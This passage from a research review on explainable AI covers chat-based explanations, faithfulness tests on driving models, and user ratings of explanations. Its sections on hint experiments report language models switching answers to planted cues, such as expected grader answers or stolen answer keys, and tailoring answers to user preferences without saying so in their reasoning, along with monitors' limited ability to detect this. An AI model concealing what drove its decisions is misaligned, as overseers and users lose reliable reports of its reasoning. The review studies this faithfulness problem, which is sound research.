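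| Explanation | Correct choices, conversation | Correct choices, reading alone |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38% → 53% | 37% → 40% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% → 92% | 81% → 79% |

Conversation also raised people's ratings of their own understanding by about 1.3 points out of 7 and their trust in the explanation methods by about 0.8. People who had a conversation became more willing to use explanations in future, while those who read alone became slightly less willing.

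The experts gave participants information that the other group never received, so the gain may come from that information rather than from conversation itself. Participants asked 397 questions, many about basics such as what a deep learning model is, and a good written introduction might have answered many of these. Because experts gave the answers, the result is closer to an upper limit for a chatbot than an estimate of its likely performance. Zhang, Yang and Li also chose pictures for which the better classifiers had the more sensible explanations. They acknowledge that explanation methods are not always faithful, and an expert could raise people's trust in an unfaithful explanation just as well.

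Mindlin and colleagues gave both groups the same information. Participants first guessed whether people with certain characteristics earned more than $50,000 a year, then learned about a model that predicts this, and then tried to predict the model's answers for the original cases. One group chose questions from the menu and saw the answers as a chat, while the other received all the answers at once in a report. The chat group predicted the model's answers better (p ≈ 0.004). Based on the test statistic, a randomly chosen member of the chat group would do better than a randomly chosen reader of the report about 65 percent of the time.

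This is a more convincing test than asking people whether they understand. The groups differed on the test but not in how well they thought they understood the model. However, the analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people recruited, because the researchers removed those who failed attention checks, rushed, or justified their answers with an attribute that was irrelevant by design. If the report was duller than the chat, these exclusions may have removed different kinds of people from each group.

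Among users of the chat, those who improved most usually asked which attributes mattered most and then what would happen if one of them changed. Those who improved least tended to start with individual attributes and stop sooner. Each group had 15 people, and more motivated people may ask more questions, so this only weakly suggests that a system should start with an overview of which attributes mattered most.

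At Delft University of Technology, He and colleagues found less benefit. In their main experiment, 245 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with the AI system's prediction, which was right 70 percent of the time. One group received no explanations. A second could open any of five explanations on a dashboard, a third got the same explanations through a menu-based chat, and a fourth used a chat that also referred to the features participants had relied on in their first judgement. Another 61 people later used a version of the chat with GPT-4.

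The table shows how often people's final decisions were right, how often they kept a correct first answer when the AI system was wrong, and how long a session lasted on average.

| Group | Final accuracy | Kept a correct answer | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 34 |
| Menu chat | 67% | 23% | 52 |
| Menu chat using their own reasons | 64% | 26% | 45 |
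| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 11% | 62 |

According to the paper's abstract, conversation improved understanding, but the paper's tests found no significant difference between the menu chats and the dashboard. GPT-4 was the most fluent of the five systems, but it took the longest, and its users did significantly worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying the features that mattered to the model. They also gave up correct answers most often, a pattern known as over-reliance. The GPT-4 group joined after the main experiment. The 11 percent is imprecise because each person saw only about three wrong predictions in ten applications, but the difference from the dashboard group was still significant.

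The two experiments' results may differ because the report in Mindlin and colleagues' study presented everything at once, whereas the Delft dashboard already let people choose what to see. Perhaps people benefit from choosing a question and getting one answer at a time, and the chat format adds little. This would also suit a car or a control room, where pressing one of a few well-chosen buttons is quicker than typing.

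There is much less evidence about conversations with an agent while it is acting. *What's Happening* (2025) presents a language model that answers passengers' questions about an automated car's behaviour as it drives. Average trust rose by more than 8 percent, and by over 30 percent in ordinary conditions. Given the Delft results, it is hard to count a rise in trust as a success without knowing whether the answers warranted it.

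### When people need to ask

Zhang and colleagues studied when follow-up questions are useful. Ten people saw moves by the search-and-rescue agents, each with an explanation based on the decision path, and had five minutes to question GPT-4 about it. They then reported whether the chat had helped them understand the agent or whether the first explanation had been enough. Their questions were mostly requests for clarification, what-if questions and requests for a shorter answer.

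The 40 responses depended on the agent's strategy. Participants tended to assume that an agent would clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as it found them. They found the chat helpful when the agent surprised them by exploring every room first, but did not need it when the agent did what they expected. The study had only ten participants, and it measured whether they felt helped, not whether GPT-4's answers were right. The 2025 version of the work includes a study design in which participants predict the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The same test would show whether participants learned anything about the agent from the chat.

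Still, the finding suggests a way to decide when to offer an explanation. When GPT-4 explained moves without the decision path, its explanations reflected the same assumption the participants made. A builder could therefore give a language model only the situation, have it predict what a sensible agent would do next, and explain the real agent's move when it differs from the prediction. This method would miss a move that fits two strategies, like the engineer's step east, until a later move showed which strategy the agent was following.

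## Testing whether the explanation matches the decision

People can find an explanation helpful even when it is wrong. Researchers test whether an explanation matches the process behind the decision by changing one thing and seeing what else changes.

### Three ways to test one sentence

Suppose a driving model writes "Stopping for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" and plans a stop. A researcher can test that sentence in three ways:

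- *Edit the explanation.* Keep the camera images, replace the sentence with "The crosswalk is clear, so keep going", and have the model plan again. If the car now drives on, the words affect the path.
- *Edit the input.* Remove the pedestrian from the images and run the whole model again. If the car drives on and the new explanation doesn't mention a pedestrian, the pedestrian affected both the path and the words.
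- *Predict new cases.* Show the sentence to a person or another model and ask what the car will do in similar scenes, for instance with the pedestrian waiting on the kerb. Then compare these predictions with ones made without the sentence.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the explanation | The words influence the action | The words are true, or mention every cause |
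| Edit the input | The named thing influences the action and the words | The words influence the action, or nothing else did |
| Predict new cases | The explanation contains information about how the system behaves | The information came from the process that made the decision |

Failed tests are also easy to misread. If the traffic light is red, the car will still stop after the pedestrian is removed, even though the pedestrian alone would have been enough to stop it. And if the path doesn't change to match the edited sentence, the original sentence may still be true. Model B from the earlier example plans its path without using its own words, but it does change lanes because of the fallen tree.

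A test can also pass or fail by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations when it runs twice on the same input, so a single run is not definitive evidence. A tester should run each version several times and check how much the output varies without any edit.

### Editing the words of four driving models

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, October 2026) applies the first two tests to four driving models. AutoVLA writes structured reasoning, then produces its path piece by piece with that text in its context. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene, but its planner receives an internal summary instead of the text. The other two are Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. The study used the released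 version of Alpamayo-R1, which was trained only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning.

Each model first wrote its own reasoning. The researchers then edited it in five ways and had the model compute a new path from the same images:

- *Delete* removes the text.
- *Filler* replaces it with dots and line breaks of the same length.
- *Swap* inserts a decision from another scene.
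- *Mistake* has a language model rewrite the decision, for example from nudging left around a stopped truck to nudging right.
- *Negate* reverses the decision with a fixed template, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to carrying on because the path is clear.

Delete and Filler test whether the model needs any text in that position. The other three test whether the meaning of the text matters.

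A path may also shift merely because the wording is different. The researchers therefore had a language model paraphrase each reason without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For an edit T in scene s, the remaining effect is

Δₜ(s) = D(aₜ, a₀) − D(aₚ, a₀),

where a₀ is the path from the original reason, aₜ the path from the edited one and aₚ the path from the paraphrase. D is the average distance between matching points on two paths.

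In an example with invented figures, a path has three points. Reversing the decision moves them by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 metres, an average of 0.5. The paraphrase moves them by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 metres, an average of 0.3. The change in meaning therefore accounts for 0.2 metres. For scale, Manalu and colleagues also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. If blanking moves it 2.5 metres, the effect of meaning is 8 percent of that. If the paraphrase's effect were not subtracted, the figure would be 20 percent.

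The table shows each average effect as a percentage of the blanking effect, calculated from the distances in the paper. It covers 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV.

| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
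| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

Removing the text from AutoVLA and ORION changed their paths more than altering its meaning did. An empty reason, or one replaced with dots, is unlike anything these models normally process, so it could disturb the path even if they never used the content. Rewriting ORION's text to state the opposite decision changed its path slightly less than paraphrasing the text without changing its meaning.

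Alpamayo-1.5 is the only model that responded substantially to all three changes of meaning, and it hardly responded to deletion. According to the paper, the two Alpamayo models differ only in their later training, so reinforcement learning probably made the path depend more on what the words mean, although this compares only one pair of models.

Manalu and colleagues describe the link between words and path as weak because even the largest effect of the words' meaning is about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That scale is useful for comparing models, but it is a severe standard, since blanking the cameras removes the car's view of the road and nobody would want a sentence to have that much influence. The measure also ignores direction, so a car that moves left when told to nudge right scores the same as one that moves right. The forced decisions in Commit2Drive are a more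 direct test because the researchers checked whether the path matched the decision.

In *CausalDriveBench*, contradictory reasons, such as emergency braking and hard acceleration for the same scene, had even less influence as long as the model had either its camera images or a record of its recent motion.

### Removing the object from the scene

For the second test, Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in each model's own reason, such as a stopped truck, from every frame and camera view where it appeared. They did this for AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models, with 104 to 164 objects per model.

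Erasing an object convincingly means removing its traces too, because the model can still infer that a vehicle is there if the red glow of its tail lights stays on the road. The researchers compared three editing tools and had five people rate the results. They chose the tool that also removed shadows and reflections. It averaged 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 for the next best. They then discarded any scene where traces of the object remained.

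When the models ran again on the edited images, their new reasons no longer treated the removed object as present. But their paths did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original reason for nudging right was that a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. With the truck removed, its output changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

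Manalu and colleagues judged these cases by inspection and do not report how often the mismatch occurred. The result for the words is also fairly easy to achieve, because a model that only describes the scene will stop mentioning a truck that is no longer there, whether or not the truck affected the path.

### The same words with different actions

A researcher can also compare a model's text with its actions without editing anything. Manalu and colleagues took scenes in which a model's text described a move to the left or right and checked which side its path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance.

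This nearly reverses the ranking from the editing test. The meaning of AutoVLA's words has little effect on its path, but they describe the path's direction well. Presumably the model derives both from the same images and driving instructions, as model B does. For a passenger who only wants to know which way the car is about to go, AutoVLA is the better of the two.

The Alpamayo figures may be partly due to how the researchers measured direction. A car that nudges right around a truck on a road that bends left will still end up on the left, so its path would count as contradicting a correct statement that it nudged right. Comparing the path with the centre of the lane would be a more accurate test of small manoeuvres.

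Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Same, Act Differently*, asked how much of an action someone could infer from the words alone. They gave a language model only Alpamayo's reason for each of 1,181 driving clips and had it predict whether the planned path would stop within 6.4 seconds. It was right 84.3 percent of the time. However, only 24.5 percent of the paths stopped, so always predicting "no stop" would have been right 75.5 percent of the time. When the language model predicted a stop, the path stopped in 63.6 percent of cases.

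Some of the errors occur because the model reuses its sentences. It gave 258 different reasons across 1,181 clips, and 36.9 percent of clips had a reason that also appeared with the opposite outcome. The most common reason, about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared with 245 paths that were 10 to 208 metres long.

That sentence could be true every time, since a car keeping its distance stops in a queue and drives on when traffic is moving, but a supervisor can't tell from it whether the car will stop. Feng and colleagues also showed that deliberately altered images can make the planned path unsafe while the wording of the reason stays the same. They recommend that a monitor check the planned path itself.

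Language models can also give similar reasoning for opposite answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared each model's reasoning on questions it answered in opposite ways under two conditions. The two pieces of reasoning were 96 percent as similar to each other as when the answer stayed the same. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly along with its answer.

### Hints that change a language model's answer

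The usual input test for language models adds a cue instead of removing one. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint that points to a wrong option, such as the expert's endorsement in Eftekharizadeh's experiments. They keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted option. A judge, usually another language model, then checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The score is

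number of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / number of switched answers.

In 2025, Chen and others found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, which switched their answers in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

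| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data about the question contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

The two lowest rates are for pressure to agree with somebody or to be consistent, which is common in ordinary conversation, unlike stolen answer keys. An average over all five hints may therefore make a model's explanations look more complete than they would be in everyday use.

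Young's score for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, nearly double the 2025 figure for a model of the same name. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser judge and possible changes to the model explain the difference, so the newer figures do not by themselves show that models have improved. The judging method can affect the score as much as the model does. For the professor hint, a judge that checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave a score of 53.9 percent, while a method that began by accepting any matching phrase gave 97.3 percent.

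Users often see only the final answer, which is much less complete than the reasoning trace. By a rough keyword count, 87.5 percent of the traces Young studied mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 percent. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the trace anyway.

Young also ran each question only once with each hint. Some answers may have switched for reasons unrelated to the hint, in which case it was correct to leave the hint out of the reasoning.

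### Cues that reach an agent through its tools

In most of these experiments the hint is part of the question, but an agent also picks up information from emails, files and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which opinions differ, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's own leanings. The evidence came either in the user's message or in a tool result. It either stated the preference outright or was raw material, such as chat messages, from which the model had to infer it.

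The researchers set a higher standard than a mention. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, because a trace can note that the user is conservative and then argue for the conservative side as though on its merits. They also calculated how often a model adopted the preference without stating this:

U = F × (1 − V),

where F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision. If half of the answers follow the preference and 60 percent of these state the decision, then U = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or one answer in five.

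All 15 models stated the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, with differences in V from 0.08 to 0.77. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. A system prompt that asked the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in U between tool evidence and evidence in the user's message for seven models and widened it for four. For four of those seven, U rose when the evidence was in the user's message, so those explanations became less complete.

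Gema and colleagues then asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect tailored answers. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Seeing the reasoning as well as the rest of the transcript raised the score by at most 0.019, and by no detectable amount when the evidence came through a tool. An agent that acknowledges hints in the chat window may therefore still leave out the influence of something it read in a file. Builders should plant test cues where their agent will get information once deployed.

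### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the two phases of the prediction test. In the first, a predictor receives a question, the model's answer and a slightly different question, and predicts how the model will answer the new question. In the second, the predictor also receives the explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used both people and language models as predictors.

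In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues turn the improvement between the phases into a score:

G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, so G is 0.30.

One study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them drawn from real records. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Five predictor models then predict its answer for another patient who differs in one or two respects. The explanations improved these predictions for all 18 models, removing between 11.0 and 36.5 percent of the errors, depending on the model. Reasoning traces gave similar results. These results are more favourable than those of the hint experiments.

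Mayne and colleagues tested whether the information came from the model itself by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Averaged by model family, G fell from 30.2–35.9 percent to 28.0–33.2 percent. They treat the 1.7 to 4.3 point advantage of the model's own explanations as evidence of self-knowledge. The advantage was consistent, but explanations from a model that had no part in the decision still gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, since a sensible reason for one answer often helps predict the next.

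Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5.8 to 15.1 percent of cases for the ten models listed, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Users can't tell from the average gain whether a particular explanation is misleading.

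The score also varied by subject, from 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas to 42.8 percent for diabetes. No explanation could have raised the score to 100 percent, because a model that answers inconsistently is partly unpredictable. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could have reached 77.8 percent, while the model's explanations scored 35.6 percent.

These are yes-or-no decisions about short lists of facts, whereas Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a programming function called randomNum and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were called "max" and "min", although the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When an investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30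 attempts. This result supports the explanation that the names misled Gemma, and it can be used to score predictions about the effect of renaming the inputs.

Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on hints and on kinds of conversation that they hadn't been trained on, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones because they included confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

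Unlike Mayne and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of self-knowledge. In their tests, a model trained on data about another model predicted that model's behaviour as well as it predicted its own. Both results may be correct, because the tasks differ and the advantage that Mayne and colleagues measured was small. Neither result gives a builder much reason to assume that a model's own explanation is better than one from a capable outside model.

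### Why the tests disagree

An explanation can be wrong in several ways, so it can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the car's explanation is that it is slowing for a pedestrian. If a wet road also made it slow down, the explanation omits a cause. If the car would have slowed just as much without the pedestrian, the explanation gives a reason that the model did not use. If there is no pedestrian, the explanation contains a false statement.

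Hint experiments count how often explanations omit the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an omission does not make the rest of an explanation unfaithful, since a few sentences cannot cover everything a network computes. They ran the hint test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and at least 80 percent of the reasoning traces failed. They then replaced the failing traces with three dots. This changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings, and 60 percent in one, so those traces had influenced the answer even though they did not mention the hint. They also found evidence that part of a hint's effect comes through the trace, by steering the reasoning towards a different conclusion.

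Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question. For Gemma and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the hint was close to 0.9. For hints in hidden data or visual marks, extra traces made little difference. They conclude that many omissions come from limited space and selective reporting. But a user receives only one trace, which may be much less likely to mention the hint. If each trace had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning it, 16 independent traces would include a mention 89 percent of the time.

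Whether an omission matters depends on who is reading. A passenger may not need to know about the wet road, but an auditor looking for bias needs the omitted cause. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, therefore advise against relying on reasoning traces without further verification, but would still use them for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful, so the disagreement is mostly about how much a hint test can prove.

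Tests that edit the explanation can also disagree with one another. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates whether a model needs its reasoning from whether wrong reasoning constrains what it does next. In the driving results, deleting AutoVLA's text changed its path a lot, but changing the text's meaning had much less effect. Alpamayo-1.5 planned almost the same path with no text, but a wrong reason shifted it. A builder who ran only the deletion test would have concluded that Alpamayo-1.5's text had no effect.

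### Choosing a test

The best test depends mainly on where the explanation comes from:

- *Imitated human commentary:* Edit the situation and rerun the agent. Editing the comment is pointless, because the comment never reaches the agent.
- *A surrogate:* Change the conditions that the explanation names and run the real agent. Include situations where the surrogate's rule and the stated reason predict different actions, such as rubble in the south.
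- *Translated activations:* Turn each important claim into a prediction about an edited prompt, then run the model. For claims that no edit to the prompt can test, alter the activation and use a strong control.
- *A model's account of itself:* Plant cues where the agent will find them in use, and count how often the account mentions the ones that changed its decision. Then run the prediction test, with another model's explanation for comparison.
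- *Reasoning before the action:* Change the meaning of the words, subtract the effect of a paraphrase, and check that the action moves in the stated direction. Then edit the input to find out whether the stated reason matters.

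## Finding out which explanations people rate as good

An explanation can match the process behind a decision and still confuse or bore the reader, so researchers also ask people to rate explanations. Ratings are quick to collect, and much of the advice on making explanations readable is based on them, but they measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Three robots that made the same moves

In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues turned *Frogger* into a survival story. They asked 53 people to imagine being confined to a protective dome while robots crossed a dangerous field to fetch their food. Each person watched six videos, three of successes and three of failures. Three robots made identical moves and differed only in how they expressed themselves:

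- The *rationalizing* robot gave reasons from the trained network, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- The *action-declaring* robot announced its move, for example "I will move right", without a reason.
- The *numerical* robot displayed only utility values, which are estimates of how good each move is.

Participants ranked the robots, which they knew as A, B and C, by how satisfying their expressions were. The rationalizing robot received the most first places, the action-declaring robot the most second places and the numerical robot the most third places. All three pairwise differences were statistically significant.

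The most common reason for preferring the rationalizing robot was that it explained its actions. People also liked its personality, and one wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot". A few preferred the action-declaring robot because the other one "talks too much".

A Q-learning agent chooses by comparing utility values, so the output of the robot ranked last came closest to reporting how the agent decided. People can therefore be more satisfied with an explanation that is less faithful.

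The ranking also doesn't show that the reasons themselves made the difference, because the rationalizing robot's comments were also longer and had more personality than the announcements. A fourth robot that was just as chatty but gave empty reasons would have helped to separate these effects. Earlier research cited in *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) found that even explanations without any justification can produce trust.

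### Four ratings and five features

For the 2019 commentator, Ehsan and colleagues replaced the single ranking with four ratings. They showed 128 people five videos, each of one move by the frog with three rationales beside it. The *candidate* rationale came from the trained network. The *exemplary* rationale was the human explanation in their collection that three researchers had agreed was best for that move. The third was a human explanation picked at random, which often had nothing to do with the move. Half the participants saw focused-view candidates, based on the 7×7 window, and half saw complete-view candidates, based on the whole board.

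For each rationale, participants used a five-point scale to agree or disagree with four statements:

- *Confidence:* it makes me confident that the character can do its task.
- *Human-likeness:* it looks as if a human made it.
- *Adequate justification:* it adequately justifies the action.
- *Understandability:* it helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did.

Candidates of both types scored well above random rationales on all four measures, with an estimated advantage of 1.90. Exemplary rationales scored higher still. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that random text is a weak baseline, and that beating it shows only that the network's comments were not nonsense.

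The exemplary rationales received lower ratings from people who saw them next to complete-view candidates than from people who saw them next to focused-view ones. Both groups read the same exemplary text, so participants were probably rating the three rationales against one another. A rationale's score in this study therefore depends on the rationales shown with it as well as on its own text.

Participants also had to explain their ratings in writing. From these comments, Ehsan and colleagues identified five features that seemed to matter.

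| Feature | What it means | Ratings it influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual accuracy | Correctly describes the relevant events on the board | Confidence, justification, understandability |
| Intelligibility | Is coherent and mostly free of errors | Confidence, human-likeness |
| Awareness | Shows a grasp of how the game works | Confidence, justification |
| Relatability | Gives the reason in a way the reader identifies with | Human-likeness, understandability |
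| Strategic detail | Shows foresight and planning | Confidence, human-likeness |

Good grammar was not enough to give people confidence unless the rationale also showed awareness or strategic detail. Incoherent text and stating the obvious both lowered confidence. When judging understandability, people cared more about whether a rationale fitted the situation than about its length, and some asked themselves whether they would have given the same reason.

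Two of the features had mixed effects on ratings of human-likeness. Some participants took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others thought only a human could write without errors. Likewise, some associated planning with people and others with computers. Adding either feature therefore won't reliably raise the rating, and the only clear reason to try is if the explainer is a character in a game.

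The table is best read as a list of hypotheses to test. Ehsan and colleagues inferred the effects of the five features from what people wrote about their own ratings, without varying each feature separately. People's explanations of their preferences can leave out the real cause, as they did in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment.

"Contextual accuracy" also means accuracy about the board. Participants could see the board in the video, so they could catch a comment that mentioned a car that wasn't there, but not one that mentioned a real car the agent had ignored.

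The moves in this study came from human players, so there was no agent for the rationales to be right or wrong about. When participants agreed that a rationale helped them understand why "the agent" moved, they were rating a machine-written guess at why a person had moved. Their ratings are good evidence that the rationales were plausible, which is what Ehsan and colleagues set out to establish, but no evidence that they were faithful.

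### Why people preferred the whole-board comments

In a second study, 65 new participants compared the focused-view and complete-view rationales directly. They chose which gave them more confidence in the agent, which they would want from a companion robot that had made a mistake, and which they would want from one that had done something unexpected but not wrong.

| Question | Focused view | Complete view |
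|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 15 | 48 |
| Failure | 17 | 46 |
| Unexpected behaviour | 18 | 45 |

On every question, about three-quarters of the recorded choices were for the complete view. Participants found the focused-view comments easier to read but short-sighted, and said the complete-view comments showed planning. They wanted enough detail to fix the problem after a failure, and wanted to know how the robot saw the situation after unexpected behaviour. A minority preferred the simpler comments after a failure because it would be easier to look for the mistake one step at a time.

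One participant praised the complete-view comments for taking into account "the entire picture". Ehsan and colleagues welcome this as confirmation of their design, since the participant had correctly guessed how the two versions differed. But the remark also raises a concern about faithfulness, because people preferred text that could cite things the agent did not need to see.

Their reasons also assumed that the comments were true. One participant hoped to catch mistakes early by "knowing what [the agent] was planning to do", and another wanted to "fix a problem within that reasoning". Neither would work, and an engineer who followed such a comment would look for the fault in reasoning that never took place.

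Complete-view comments were also longer and more detailed, so readers may have preferred them for that reason rather than for the wider view. A focused-view comment of the same length might have been rated as highly. If so, a builder could satisfy readers while keeping the focused view's window.

### Eight kinds of explanation

The *Frogger* studies compare explanations of one general kind. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared seven kinds with one another and with no explanation. Its 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about short everyday stories, such as one about a runner injured a week before a marathon. A virtual agent, pictured as a small humanoid robot, suggested an answer.

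Everyone began with five questions without explanations and then filled in a questionnaire, which provided a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of eight conditions for the fourteen main questions. On five of these, the agent was wrong and its explanations supported the wrong answer. Afterwards, participants filled in the first questionnaire again, along with established questionnaires on trust and on how socially competent the agent seemed.

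The table shows average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Condition | What participants saw with each suggestion | Perceived explainability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The second-likeliest answer and what would have to change to make it the likeliest | 177 (24.2) | 64.7 |
| Case-based | Three similar stories with their answers | 172 (18.3) | 66.2 |
| Templated language | A sentence naming the most relevant detail | 170 (18.3) | 63.5 |
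| Feature importance | A relevance score for each detail | 167 (30.3) | 61.8 |
| Crowd-sourced | The percentage of experts who chose the answer | 166 (25.4) | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | A flow chart with three true-or-false checks | 164 (34.7) | 61.0 |
| No explanation | Only the suggestion | 158 (35.3) | 63.1 |
| Probability scores | A probability for each answer | 145 (42.3) | 61.3 |

Counterfactual explanations were the only kind to score significantly higher than no explanation. Probability scores were significantly worse than all six other kinds of explanation.

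It would be a mistake to conclude that the other kinds do nothing. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a study needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people in each group. For half a standard deviation that is 63 people, and Silva and colleagues had about 36 per condition. Case-based explanations beat no explanation by 14 points, which is roughly half a standard deviation. The study could easily have missed a real benefit of that size, especially as it also had to correct for comparing many pairs of conditions.

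Two of the conditions were meant to contain the same information in different forms. The probability table might list 85, 10, 5 and 0 percent, while the crowd-sourced sentence would say that 85 percent of experts agreed on this answer. The sentence scored 21 points higher, although it left out three of the four numbers. Silva and colleagues suggest that people can infer from the sentence that the agent chose its answer by following the experts. That makes it a different explanation, not only a different format. Templated language and feature importance make a cleaner comparison, and there the sentence scored only 3 points higher than the table of scores.

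There were no experts, however, and no model produced the suggestions. The researchers wrote every explanation and refined them in trials. This kept the quality high and consistent, which makes sense for comparing forms, but it also means that the scores can't show how well any of these explanations would do if software generated them. When a real system gives a counterfactual, somebody can test it by changing the input, and it may turn out to be false. The invented counterfactuals can't be tested this way, so their ratings don't account for that possibility.

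A later experiment, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), found a similar result for counterfactuals. People who could interact with counterfactual explanations reported more trust and understanding than people who received static explanations, though sometimes with more mental effort. The interaction may have contributed as much to this difference as the type of explanation.

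### The questionnaire behind the scores

The main outcome in the study by Silva and colleagues is *perceived explainability*: how well people say that an explanation lets them understand, use and reproduce the system's reasoning. Their questionnaire has 30 statements, each with a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They cover three dimensions:

- *Transparency* is whether people can see how the agent reached its answer, as in "I understood the agent's reasoning."
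- *Usability* is whether the explanation helps with the task, as in "The explanations were useful."
- *Simulatability* is whether people think they could reproduce the process, as in "I am able to follow the agent's decision-making process step-by-step."

The score is the sum of all 30 answers, after reversing the answers to negative statements such as "I could not figure out how the agent arrived at its suggestions." If each answer is scored from 1 to 7, the total can range from 30 to 210, and a person who chose the middle answer every time would score 120.

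The group that received no explanations still tended to agree with statements such as "The explanations were useful". Its score was 158, an average of 5.3 out of 7 per statement. People in this group may have treated the suggestions as explanations, or just been agreeable.

People who tend to agree with statements get higher scores, because twenty of the statements are positive and only ten are negative. Somebody who strongly agreed with all of them would score 20 × 7 + 10 × 1 = 150, which is higher than the average for probability scores. With fifteen statements of each type, the same person would score 120. The absolute scores therefore mean little, and only differences between randomly assigned groups are worth interpreting.

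Silva and colleagues also produced a 14-statement version by *factor analysis*, a method that groups statements people tend to answer alike. They found three groups and checked each with Cronbach's alpha,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σ Vᵢ / V),

where k is the number of statements, Vᵢ is the variance of the answers to statement i and V is the variance of the total. When people answer the statements in a similar way, V is much larger than the sum of the Vᵢ and alpha approaches 1. The three values were 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81, and researchers usually accept anything above 0.7.

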